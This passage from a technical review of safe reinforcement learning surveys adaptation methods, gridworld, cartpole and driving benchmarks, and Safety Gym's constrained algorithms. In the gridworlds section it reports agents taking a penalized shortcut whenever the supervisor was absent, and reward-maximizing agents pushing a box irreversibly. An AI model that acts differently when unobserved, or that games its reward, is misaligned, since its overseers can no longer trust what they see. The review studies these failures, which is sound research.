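Here R(A) is the mean predicted reward. For each step in the sequence, the agent finds the share of networks whose predicted chance of a catastrophe is above a threshold β, and g(A) is the sum of these shares. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5 and λ to 10,000 times the number of networks.

If two of the five networks predict a catastrophe at one step, g(A) is 0.4 and the penalty is 50,000 × 0.4 = 20,000. The bonus for completing the turn in the driving task is only 100, so in practice the agent chooses the sequence with the fewest predicted catastrophes and uses reward to break ties.

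Because of the threshold, g(A) is closer to a count of votes than to a probability. If all five networks estimate a 49% chance of collision, no estimate exceeds the threshold and the penalty is zero. Lowering β to 0.25 would penalize this case, but it did not reliably reduce failures. In the driving task, the agent often did not turn at all, and it sometimes hit other road edges that it had not encountered in training. With β at 0.75, it had the most collisions when the car was wider than in training.

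### Protocol and baselines

In the first three tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 10 adaptation episodes and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. The hand task had 15 adaptation episodes of 35 attempts each. The researchers reported the best return so far and the total number of catastrophes.

They compared CARL with three other approaches:

- MB + Finetune uses the same kind of networks, source training and updates as CARL, but always plans for the highest average reward.
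- RARL trains an agent against an adversary that disturbs it, for example by pushing the pole. Zhang and colleagues gave it 2 or 20 times as many source episodes as CARL.
- PPO-MAML searches for initial settings that a few updates can adapt to a new environment. It had 1,500 times as many source episodes. CARL trained on about 50 episodes in cartpole, which puts PPO-MAML at about 75,000.

The comparison with MB + Finetune is the most informative because the two methods differ only in how they score plans in the target environment. PPO-MAML did not train stably on the driving and hand tasks, and RARL could not learn the hand task.

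### Results

Caution helped most clearly in the driving task. With the widest car, CARL (State) was the only method that completed the turn. The others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode, while it did so much less often and improved as it adapted. It drove more slowly, took wider turns and sometimes backed up before finishing. Zhang and colleagues also ran the same trained networks with and without caution on a car of width 0.15. The cautious agent finished the turn, while the other clipped the corner. Because both agents used the same networks, better predictions cannot explain the difference.

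On the half-cheetah, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400 and had the fewest catastrophes. MB + Finetune and the longer-trained RARL reached nearly 1,200, though RARL had a catastrophe in every episode. CARL (Reward) reached 750, well below the same planner with no caution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that avoiding low rewards is not enough to keep the robot's head off the floor.

The hand results were similar. CARL (State) dropped the balls less often than MB + Finetune at all six sizes and earned more reward at five of them. CARL (Reward) dropped them more often than MB + Finetune.

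Cartpole was much harder. At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all methods had a catastrophe in nearly every episode. With the longest pole, both versions of CARL still reached returns above 70 by keeping the pole up for longer before it fell, while the other methods barely improved.

When the pole's length or the car's width was within the training range, CARL (State) did slightly worse than the best of the other methods because it was more cautious than it needed to be.

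### Delayed failures and hidden bad episodes

Delaying a failure is useful if it gives the agent more data or gives a person time to step in. But if each fall breaks the machine, an agent that falls in all 10 episodes needs 10 repairs, whether it falls after 20 steps or after 100. Cartpole with a long pole therefore shows that CARL (State) can delay failure, and the driving task is better evidence that it can prevent failure.

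The reward figures may also make adaptation look smoother than it was, because they plot the best return so far, which does not fall after a bad episode.

The failure counts are hard to convert into a rate. The main text describes 10 adaptation episodes, but a plot in the appendix uses six evaluation points with five trials each, for a maximum of 30 catastrophes in cartpole and driving. The counts are therefore better for comparing how often the methods failed than for estimating how often an agent would fail in use.

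CARL (State) also depends on labelled failures in its source data. A simulator can supply these easily, but someone must define the catastrophe, and the source environments must produce enough examples of it. With too few examples, the agent can still fail, as in the collisions with unfamiliar road edges. Designers also choose which property to vary. Practice with cars of many widths may help an agent drive a wider car, but it gives little reason to expect safe behaviour when the brakes fail.

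### A second test of the disabled joint

CARL's half-cheetah result did not hold up well in a later comparison. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adapted the task and added a similar one with the ant, a four-legged robot. CARL made little progress at running in either task, and mostly avoided violations for that reason. *MESA* attributes the lack of progress to CARL's planning algorithm. It also plots learning curves, which can show poor later episodes that a best-so-far score would hide, but the two papers' setups differed in other ways too.

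The paper's own method, MESA, learns from stored records of earlier accidents. It trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future constraint violation, on data from several source environments. It then adjusts the critic with a small dataset from the target environment. When the estimated risk gets too high, a recovery policy takes over. In the two tasks with disabled joints, MESA violated constraints less often than the other methods while doing the task about as well as the best of them. Across all tasks, it reduced violations by at most a factor of about two. On cartpole, with a target pole length of 1, it did about as well as the other methods.

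These counts begin after the agent has received its target data. The half-cheetah's target dataset contained 40,000 steps, including 2,400 violations, and the ant's contained 11,200 violations. Luo and colleagues collected this data with a random policy and let episodes continue after a violation, so one fall could produce many unsafe steps. MESA still worked well with a quarter of the half-cheetah data, or about 10 episodes. If violations were evenly spread, that quarter would include about 600 unsafe steps on the damaged robot before the test began.

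They also trained MESA on joints that had lost all power and tested it on joints that kept 50% to 95% of their power. It had fewer violations than a critic trained on all the source data at once. Partial failures are probably more common in real robots than total ones, so this test usefully extends the 2020 design.

### Smaller changes and a safe starting policy

In a newer version of the test, the physical change is small enough that the old policy remains safe. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, trained policies in six simulated tasks, then altered the simulators to imitate a move to real hardware.

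| Task | Change after training | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Pole length from 0.6 to 0.8 | The pole drops |
| Half-cheetah | Thickness of the back link from 0.046 to 0.066 | The robot falls |
| Ant | Thickness of the leg joint from 0.08 to 0.18 | The robot falls |
| Swimmer | Length of two body links from 0.1 to 0.3 | The robot moves backwards |
| Lunar lander | Added wind of 3 m/s | The craft tips over or crashes |
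| Mountain car | Engine power from 0.015 to 0.013 | The car does not end at the goal |

The agent keeps its old policy and learns a constant correction to each action, using one number for cartpole and six for the half-cheetah. It tries one set of corrections at a time and measures the resulting reward. A trial counts as safe if the reward is above a threshold. The agent uses past trials to predict the lowest plausible reward for nearby corrections, and tries only those predicted to stay above the threshold. Like the rover, it expands a safe set, but its set consists of policies.

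It is hard to know how sharply the reward can change between neighbouring corrections. SafeOpt, an earlier method, makes the user guess the norm of the reward function, a number that bounds this change. Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm by generating 1,000 random functions that fit the trials so far and choosing a value near the top of their norms. Their method improved the reward in all six tasks without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when the guess was too low, and usually explored little or stopped early when it was too high.

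The formal guarantee is weaker than this record. With the settings used, it gives 99% confidence that the probability of all trials being safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It also assumes that the norm of the real reward function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, which nobody can check in practice.

Tokmak and colleagues lengthened the pole by only a third, and their agent started with a policy that still kept it upright. With the longest poles in the 2020 test, almost every method failed in almost every episode, so it is unclear where a safe starting policy would come from. The results from Tokmak and colleagues show that an agent can safely improve after a modest change, which is easier than avoiding failure after a drastic one.

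### Working out the new physics during an episode

Another approach is for the agent to identify the new physics while it acts. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues varied gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia for two simulated robots in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025). They drew values from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the hardest tests.

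The agent has a fixed set of learned functions that describe possible motion. It finds the mixture of these functions that best fits its recent movements and gives the mixture's weights to its policy. A safety filter, or shield, uses the same mixture to predict the results of several possible actions and subtracts a margin for error from each action's predicted safety.

Suppose the shield predicts that an action will leave the robot 0.30 from an obstacle, and the allowance for prediction error is 0.10. The shield subtracts this allowance twice, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's, which leaves 0.10, so it accepts the action. If worse recent predictions have raised the allowance to 0.20, the result is −0.10 and the shield rejects the action. This makes the agent more cautious when the physics is unfamiliar. If no action passes, the shield picks the one with the highest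 result.

Outside the training range, the full method had one of the best combinations of return and cost rate in all four tasks. Some competing methods also had few violations, but earned much less reward. The result is more convincing because the competing methods received the true values of the hidden parameters. However, Kwon and colleagues used only three seeds. They also added obstacles in the hardest tests, so the results don't separate the effect of new physics from the effect of more obstacles.

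Kwon and colleagues' theorem limits the average share of unsafe steps to the error rate of the predictions, provided a safe action is always available. They set this rate to 2%, which allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. That may be acceptable for brief contact with a marked zone, but not for collisions with people. The method also needs data for its motion functions, which they collected over a million steps before training the policy.

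### A limit on every adaptation episode

The 2020 test counts catastrophes over the whole adaptation period and sets no limit for any one episode. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add such a limit. They require

E[cost of test episode k] ≤ d for every k

so the agent must stay within its budget on average in the very first test episode as well as in later ones. Its network weights stay fixed, and it adapts by using the history of earlier episodes as an input.

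Most of the tests by Moeini and colleagues change the locations of goals and obstacles but not the physics. One task is a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, where the agent sees only its own position and discovers an obstacle by stepping on it. The goal and obstacles are mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. Moeini and colleagues argue that many earlier tests of adaptation are too easy because an agent can succeed by interpolation. If training goals are on the black squares of a chessboard, for example, a goal on a white square is new but always lies between familiar ones. In the 2020 test, a pole length of 0.6 counts as interpolation by this standard, but 2.5 does not.

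Over successive episodes, the agent's return rose and its cost fell, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. SafeMeta, an earlier method that updates its weights in the target, did not reduce violations in these tests.

### Safe transfer from simulation

Some recent methods avoid learning in the target. The usual way to prepare a policy for transfer is domain randomization, which trains it in many simulated worlds with different physics. The safety constraint normally limits the average cost over these worlds. A policy with a cost of 10 in nine worlds and 160 in a tenth has an average cost of 25, so it meets a budget of 25, but it will far exceed that budget if the real world resembles the tenth.

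As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, raise the cost of actions whose results are uncertain:

new cost = cost + λ × disagreement

SPiDR measures disagreement by applying the same action in several simulators with different physics and adding up the variances of the predicted next state. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where a small error about the physics could matter. CARL also uses a group of models to estimate risk, but it does so while planning in the target environment, whereas SPiDR finishes learning before it is deployed there.

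In six simulated tasks with altered test physics, SPiDR always met the cost limit, while ordinary domain randomization never did. In the racing car task, the training simulator left out some effects present in the test, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. On two physical robots, domain randomization also broke limits it had met in simulation. SPiDR gives up possible reward in places that are safe but hard to simulate, and it cannot correct a poor policy after transfer. As and colleagues suggest combining it with safe learning in the target environment.

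*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, a 2026 paper on lane changing, lets the agent continue learning in the new setting, with a teacher that intervenes when the agent gets into danger. The agent's crash ratio was 75% lower and its average speed 6.9% higher than with a Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the agent exceeds its cost limit. A 75% reduction could mean a fall from 40 crashes per hundred drives to 10, or from 4 to 1, so the relative figure alone does not show that the agent is safe enough to use.

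*FADA* (2026) adapts a humanoid robot's policy to new hardware, loads or terrain using a small set of trial runs. These runs are the most dangerous part of the process because the robot is still using its unadapted policy, so a safety test would have to count any falls during them.

A safety guarantee for adaptation may also cover the old environment rather than the new one. *SafeAdapt* (2026) changes a policy to suit new physics while guaranteeing that it remains safe on the source task. If a robot learned to walk on a dry floor and then adapted to a wet one, the guarantee would cover walking on the dry floor, but the robot could still slip on the wet one.

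## Grid worlds, cartpole and driving simulators

In many tests of safe exploration, failure is a single clear event, such as a robot entering water, a pole falling or a car hitting something. The designer chooses whether a failure ends the episode, lowers the reward, adds to a separate cost, or has no effect that the agent can observe. This choice affects what the agent can learn from the failure and how much harm shows up in the results.

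### Crossing an island without getting wet

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid tasks for eight safety problems. In the safe exploration task, island navigation, a robot has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps.

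The agent observes the whole grid and receives a number, the side constraint, which is its distance in moves from the nearest water. Leike and colleagues require the agent to keep this number above zero at all times, including while it learns.

This hint is enough to keep an agent out of the water if it starts at least two moves away and tries new moves only from squares at least that far away. One move changes the distance to water by at most 1, so every move is safe from a square where the distance is 2 or more. Where it is 1, at least one neighbouring square is water and the agent cannot tell which from the distance alone, but it can always go back the way it came. The rover that expands a set of safe states relies on the same reasoning. The limitation is also similar, because the agent could not cross a strip of land so narrow that every square touches water.

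Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for 1 million steps each. Neither could use the side constraint. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Random exploration probably caused many of these accidents, since Rainbow began by choosing every move at random and took 900,000 steps to reduce the share of random moves to 1%.

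An ordinary agent can thus break a hundred robots while learning to solve the task. This is weak evidence about how hard the task is for an agent that does use the side constraint. The researchers also discarded the worst quarter of their 20 training runs before averaging. This steadies the reward curves, but the discarded runs may be the ones with the most broken robots.

### Failures that the reward leaves out

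Each task in the suite also has a performance function, a second score that measures what the designers want and that the agent never receives. This score is identical to the reward in the island task, but the two differ in other tasks, where the agent can fail without losing reward.

In one of these tasks, a box blocks the agent's path to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a detour and push it sideways, which leaves room to push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the gridworlds, reports a return of 45 but a performance of only 35 for the irreversible push, and 43 on both measures for the detour. An agent that maximises reward therefore pushes the box into the corner for 2 extra points. A2C and Rainbow both disregarded whether they could move the box back. Longer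 training would not have changed this, because the reward does not include the 10-point penalty for the irreversible push.

In another task, the agent loses 30 points of reward for stepping on a marked tile, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The performance function subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut across the tile whenever the supervisor was absent. A learning agent would have a similar incentive on a real machine whose sensors miss some collisions.

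Tasks with hidden failures test whether an agent has some general caution or another source of information about danger. Leike and colleagues suggest a bias towards reversible actions, or advice from people. These tasks cannot measure how quickly an agent learns from its mistakes, because it cannot detect them. The 2026 study describes the layout and the rules of movement to its agents but never mentions safety or hidden rewards, so they must discover the dangers by experience. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives its language models even less information, only the grid as text, the agent's identity and the available actions.

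The original suite also contains a task in which exploration itself is the danger. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, but 90% of its moves are then random, so it takes much longer to reach a gold coin worth 50. As on the cliff grid, Q-learning ignores the random moves still to come, so Rainbow, which is based on it, drank the whisky. When the researchers switched Rainbow to Sarsa's update rule, it learned to walk around the flask.

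### Cartpole and its limits

Researchers have used cartpole to test controllers since the 1980s. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. It observes the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. In the standard version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent earns 1 point per step. The episode ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12° from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and otherwise ends after 500 steps.

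Some versions of cartpole add stricter limits that the agent can break without ending the episode. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires the agent to keep the pole within 0.03 radians, or about 1.7°, of vertical and the cart within 0.1 m of the centre, each with a chosen probability. An absolute ban on violations would make no sense here, because the pole starts at a random angle of up to 0.05 radians to either side, so 40% of episodes begin outside the limit.

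*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a cartpole task in which the cost grows with how far the pole goes past its limit. This gives the agent a measure of how serious each violation is, but a total cost of 10 could come from one large violation or a hundred small ones.

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, let designers set limits on the force as well as on the cart and pole. Each limit takes the form

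c(state, force) ≤ 0 at every step

and the environment reports after each step whether the agent has met it. They compared several methods by the share of time each spent in violation after different amounts of training data.

Two of the methods started with a model of how the cart and pole move. GP-MPC plans ahead with the model and corrects it with data. The other uses a control barrier function, a formula for checking whether an action keeps the system inside a safe set, and changes actions that fail the check. Both needed far less data to reduce violations than PPO with a safety layer, a network trained beforehand to adjust unsafe actions. After training, these three methods had similar results, but ordinary PPO still violated the limits more often than the two that started with a model.

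The initial model's parameters were too high, but GP-MPC without any training data still controlled the cart about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. A rough model can therefore replace a lot of trial and error, so the comparison is a poor guide to which method learns best from scratch.

The 2020 paper *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* introduced the Real-World RL suite. In its cartpole task, the agent has to swing the pole up before balancing it. The task limits the cart's position and acceleration, and the pole's speed near its balance point. One setting makes all of these limits stricter or looser. In the basic test, the learner ignores the limits and the researchers count its violations. A separate task subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward.

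The researchers generally evaluate the policy that is learning, reasoning that a real machine has no separate test phase. They also say an agent should learn about the limits even if a hard-coded controller protects the machine, because otherwise it may settle on a policy that relies on the controller to stay within them.

### How a network forgets its failures

On the cliff grid, an agent can keep a table with a value for every action in every square, and what it learns about one square does not affect the others. Cartpole has infinitely many possible states, so a table cannot list them all, and a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network instead. Each update changes the network's predictions for many states, including states the agent has not visited for a long time.

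Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) argued in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that DQNs repeat old failures. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experience. If the store holds the last 10,000 steps and the agent fails once every 100 steps, it contains about 100 failures. After 10,000 steps without a failure, it contains none, and nothing prevents the network's estimates for dangerous states from rising again. The agent then drifts back towards those states, fails, and has to relearn to avoid them. A larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty disappears from the store along with the failure. Keeping all past experience only slows the process, since failures become an ever smaller share of the data.

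They demonstrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest near the right edge, but a player who goes past either edge falls and the episode ends. A simple policy of going right below some threshold and left above it works well. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training its policy collapsed into always going right. In cartpole, the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

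Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It works as follows:

1. After each catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger store. The number of these states is the fear radius.
2. It puts earlier states from the same episode into a safe store.
3. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of examples from the two stores. The danger store is permanent, so old failures stay in the training data.
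4. It lowers the value that the DQN learns for an action by the predicted danger of the next state.

For an action that leads to a state s′ without ending the episode, the value the DQN tries to match becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where r is the reward, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best next action, F(s′) is the fear model's prediction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues used λ = 40 in Adventure Seeker. A predicted danger of 0.5 then subtracts 20, as much as an agent could earn in 20 turns at the top of the hill.

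All their agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. In cartpole, results depended on the fear radius. With a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed many times. In the runs with many failures, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole up. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20.

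The improvement may not come only from remembering catastrophes better. Lipton and colleagues also trained an ordinary DQN more often on its stored catastrophes, which should help if forgetting is the only problem, but the DQN did no better. The fear model also warns the agent several steps before a catastrophe, and the researchers concluded that this early warning seemed necessary.

Results were mixed on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the fear model raised the score and reduced catastrophes. In *Seaquest*, it raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as without it, perhaps because the game rewards risky play.

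The method can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.01, the loss could be as much as 0.4 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if good policies almost never enter the danger zone. The agent also needs to experience some catastrophes to train the fear model, so the method can reduce repeated failures but cannot prevent the first.

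### What ending the episode does

In standard cartpole, an episode lasts up to 500 steps and each step earns 1 point, so an agent that falls at step 100 misses the other 400 points. Ending the episode therefore acts as a penalty, and the designer does not need to add one. But this penalty shrinks the later the agent falls. An agent that falls at step 490 loses only 10 points, although the fall would damage a real machine just as much as an earlier one.

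If each step costs points, ending the episode has the opposite effect. On the cliff grid, every move costs 1 point and there is no bonus for reaching the goal. The first row of the table gives the returns under the normal rules, and the other two rows show what happens if a fall ends the episode:

| Effect of a fall | Fall on the first move | Edge route, 13 moves | Top row, 17 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
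| Lose 100 points, go back to the start and continue | −113 | −13 | −17 |
| Lose 100 points and end the episode | −100 | −13 | −17 |
| Lose the usual 1 point and end the episode | −1 | −13 | −17 |

Under the last rule, the best policy is to step off the cliff immediately. A better learning algorithm would only discover this sooner.

A bonus for reaching the goal, like the 50 points on the island, makes the finished policy sensible but may not protect the agent while it learns. Suppose that drowning carries no extra penalty. An inexperienced agent that stays dry reaches the goal after 50 steps with probability q, for a return of 0, and otherwise wanders for 100 steps, for a return of −100. Its expected return is −100(1 − q). Drowning on the third step gives a return of −3, so staying dry is better only if q is above 97%, which is unlikely for an agent that has not yet learned the way. Even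 with a penalty of 50, drowning on the third step would give a return of −53, which is still better than wandering until time runs out.

The Farama Foundation offers another reward scheme for cartpole, with 0 points for each ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the agent fails. Every failure then carries the same penalty, but without discounting the agent gains nothing by failing at step 490 instead of step 10. Discounting gives it a reason to keep the pole balanced, but also makes a late failure count for almost nothing, as it does with discounted costs.

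Ending the episode at failure also limits how much harm a test can record. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) define an unsafe episode as one that contains an unsafe state, and note that this state is often the last one. If an unsafe state always ends the episode, the number of failures equals the number of unsafe episodes. An agent whose episodes always end at failure never practises recovering from one.

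The agent must also be able to distinguish a failure from the time limit. After a fall, the agent can collect no more reward, so the fallen state has a value of zero, but a pole that is still upright at step 500 could have stayed up for longer. An agent that treats both endings alike learns that a well-balanced pole sometimes has a value of zero.

### Crashes in driving simulators

Driving simulators handle crashes in different ways. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) assembles roads from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and intersections, and includes a task for safe exploration. Highway-env is simpler, and its cars follow basic equations of motion. CARLA has realistic graphics, including changes in weather and light. It leaves the task and reward to the researcher, so the table gives those used in the learning experiment published with it in 2017.

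| | MetaDrive, safe exploration | Highway-env, standard highway task | CARLA, 2017 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 240 distance readings of up to 50 m, the car's own motion, points along the route | Positions and speeds of nearby cars | Camera images and measurements such as speed |
| Actions | Steering, acceleration and braking | Change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing | Steering, throttle and brake |
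| Reward | Progress, speed and arrival | Speed and keeping to the right | Progress and speed, minus damage and driving on the pavement or in the wrong lane |
| Effect of a crash | Cost of 1 for each step in collision, and the drive continues | Lower reward, and the episode ends | Lower reward, and the episode ends |

Highway-env scales its rewards to between 0 and 1 because, according to its documentation, negative rewards could encourage an agent to crash early to end the episode. The altered cliff grid has the same problem.

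MetaDrive uses two rules for crashes. In its tests of driving on unfamiliar roads, a crash ends the drive with a reward of −5, but most of the punishment comes from lost progress. An agent that normally earns about 320 points would lose roughly half of them by crashing midway. In the safe exploration task, the car can hit something and drive on. Traffic cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles lie at random places on the road, and each step spent touching any of these, another car, a pavement or a building adds 1 to the cost. A car that scrapes along a barrier for 20 steps therefore has a cost of 20, although a person would probably call it one crash. In the Duckietown test described earlier, the first contact with the edge of the road would have ended the episode.

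Li and colleagues trained several agents on the safe exploration task for 500,000 steps, with five seeds each, and then tested them. SAC and PPO are standard algorithms. The versions with a penalty subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each collision. The Lagrangian versions and CPO have a target cost of at most 1 per drive. The last two methods in the table learned only from 36,000 recorded steps of human driving.

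| Method | Return | Cost per drive | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with penalty | 327 | 3.38 | 80% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 324 | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO with penalty | 197 | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 270 | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 21% |
| Imitation of human drivers | 102 | 1.00 | 1% |
| CQL, learning from the same recordings | 156 | 6.82 | 11% |

The Lagrangian version of SAC had 44% lower cost than the fixed-penalty version and almost the same return. It also reached its destination less often, but results varied enough between seeds that this difference may be due to chance. None of the three methods with a cost limit of 1 stayed within it in the test.

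The training curves show a larger difference between the two versions of SAC. With a fixed penalty, the cost per drive peaked just when the agent was learning fastest. The Lagrangian agent improved while staying within the limit. Li and colleagues plot the cost per drive instead of reporting the total number of crashes, but if drives last 250 steps, an agent could spend about 2,000 steps in collision over the whole of training and still be within the limit.

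CQL had no crashes during training because it did not drive then, but it had the highest cost in the test. This is the reverse of Q-learning on the cliff grid, which was unsafe during training and safe afterwards. The imitating agent had the lowest cost but almost never reached its destination.

### The limits of simulated traffic

Agents can learn to avoid crashes on familiar roads without learning to drive safely elsewhere. When Li and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on a few maps, it committed few safety violations on those maps but many on new ones. Training on more varied maps reduced the gap.

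The behaviour of other cars can also make simulated crashes too rare or too common. On generated roads, MetaDrive's traffic follows fixed rules for keeping a distance, changing lanes and braking. These cars react to the agent, and may brake in time for a reckless manoeuvre that would surprise a distracted human driver. MetaDrive can also replay traffic recorded on real roads, but the replayed cars do not react. If the agent stops where the original driver kept going, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have braked. The generated scenes also contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so an agent could have a perfect record in them without ever having to avoid a person.

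More training in simulation does not necessarily prepare agents better for real roads. Li and colleagues trained agents on generated roads and tested them on 100 scenarios built from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Adding more generated roads to the training set did not improve the results. In another experiment, they kept the training set at 100 scenarios, and agents succeeded more often when recorded scenarios replaced some of the generated ones. All of these tests took place in the simulator, not with real cars.

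## Robot navigation and locomotion with a cost budget

MetaDrive adds a cost for each step a car spends touching something, and the car can keep driving. The main suites of simulated robot tasks work the same way, usually with a budget for the average cost per episode.

### Safety Gym

Most of these suites descend from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. It has three robots. Point slides on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two wheels driven by separate motors, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk as well as to navigate.

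Each robot can face three tasks: reaching a marked circle (Goal), pressing whichever of several buttons lights up (Button), and pushing a box into a circle (Push). After each success a new target appears, and the episode continues until step 1,000. The robot also earns a small reward for getting closer to its target.

The dangers are of five kinds:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through.
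- Vases are light blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are heavy obstacles that stay where they are.
- Wrong buttons are the ones that are not lit.
- Gremlins are objects that keep moving and may run into the robot.

Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. With a budget of 25, a robot that takes 30 steps to drive through the middle of a hazard exceeds the budget in one crossing, while a robot that clips the edge for 5 steps can do so five times without exceeding it.

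The robot senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, with separate readings for each kind of object, so it doesn't have to recognise objects such as vases from images. It still has to learn which readings lead to costs. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route.

Three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty make 27 environments. Nine of them have no dangers and serve only to check that an agent can learn the task. The other 18 have a cost, and the nine at the highest level of difficulty contain more dangers.

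### How a Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty

Two of the constrained algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested use the Lagrangian method. It replaces the problem with a limit by a problem with a penalty:

maximise over policies, and minimise over λ ≥ 0: return − λ × (cost − d)

Here d is the budget and λ is the weight on cost. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it changes λ according to the cost it has just measured:

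new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose a robot can cut through the hazards, for a return of 20 and a cost of 100, or take a detour, for a return of 12 and a cost of 10. The budget is 25 and η = 0.001. The weight on cost, λ, starts at zero, so the robot cuts through. Its cost is 75 over budget, so λ rises to 0.075. Cutting through is now worth 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 and the detour 12 − 0.75 = 11.25, so the robot cuts through again and λ rises to 0.15. At that weight the detour is worth more, so the robot takes it. The detour's cost is 15 under budget, so λ falls by 0.015 at each update. After five detours λ is back at 0.075, and the robot cuts through the hazards again.

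This cycle of one dangerous policy and five cautious ones repeats forever. Its average cost is (100 + 5 × 10) / 6 = 25, exactly the budget, although every sixth policy has four times the permitted cost. Real policies change gradually, so the swings are usually smoother, but oscillation around the limit is a known weakness of the method. A variant, PPO-PID, damps the swings by also taking into account how far over budget the agent currently is and how fast its cost is changing.

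### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) has no weight that carries over from one update to the next. It builds on TRPO, an algorithm that allows only small changes to the policy at each update. Among the policies close to the current one, CPO looks for the one with the highest estimated return that satisfies

current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d

If the current cost is 40 and the budget is 25, the next policy's predicted cost must be at least 15 lower. In theory, this requirement limits how far any single update can exceed the budget, a guarantee the Lagrangian method lacks.

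In practice, CPO estimates the change in cost from a sample of episodes and a simplified model of how the policy affects cost. Suppose the real cost after each update is always 20 higher than predicted. Once the cost reaches 45, CPO chooses an update predicted to cut it by 20, but the cost stays at 45. A Lagrangian method adjusts its weight using the measured cost, so the weight would keep rising until the cost came down.

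### Results on the 18 environments

The table uses the normalised scores described earlier, in which unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure. An excess cost of zero means the final policy met the budget.

| Method | Return, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
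| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the budget but kept only about a quarter of the return. CPO kept more than three-quarters of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because the paper that introduced CPO had found the reverse. They attribute CPO's violations to errors in its approximations and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones.

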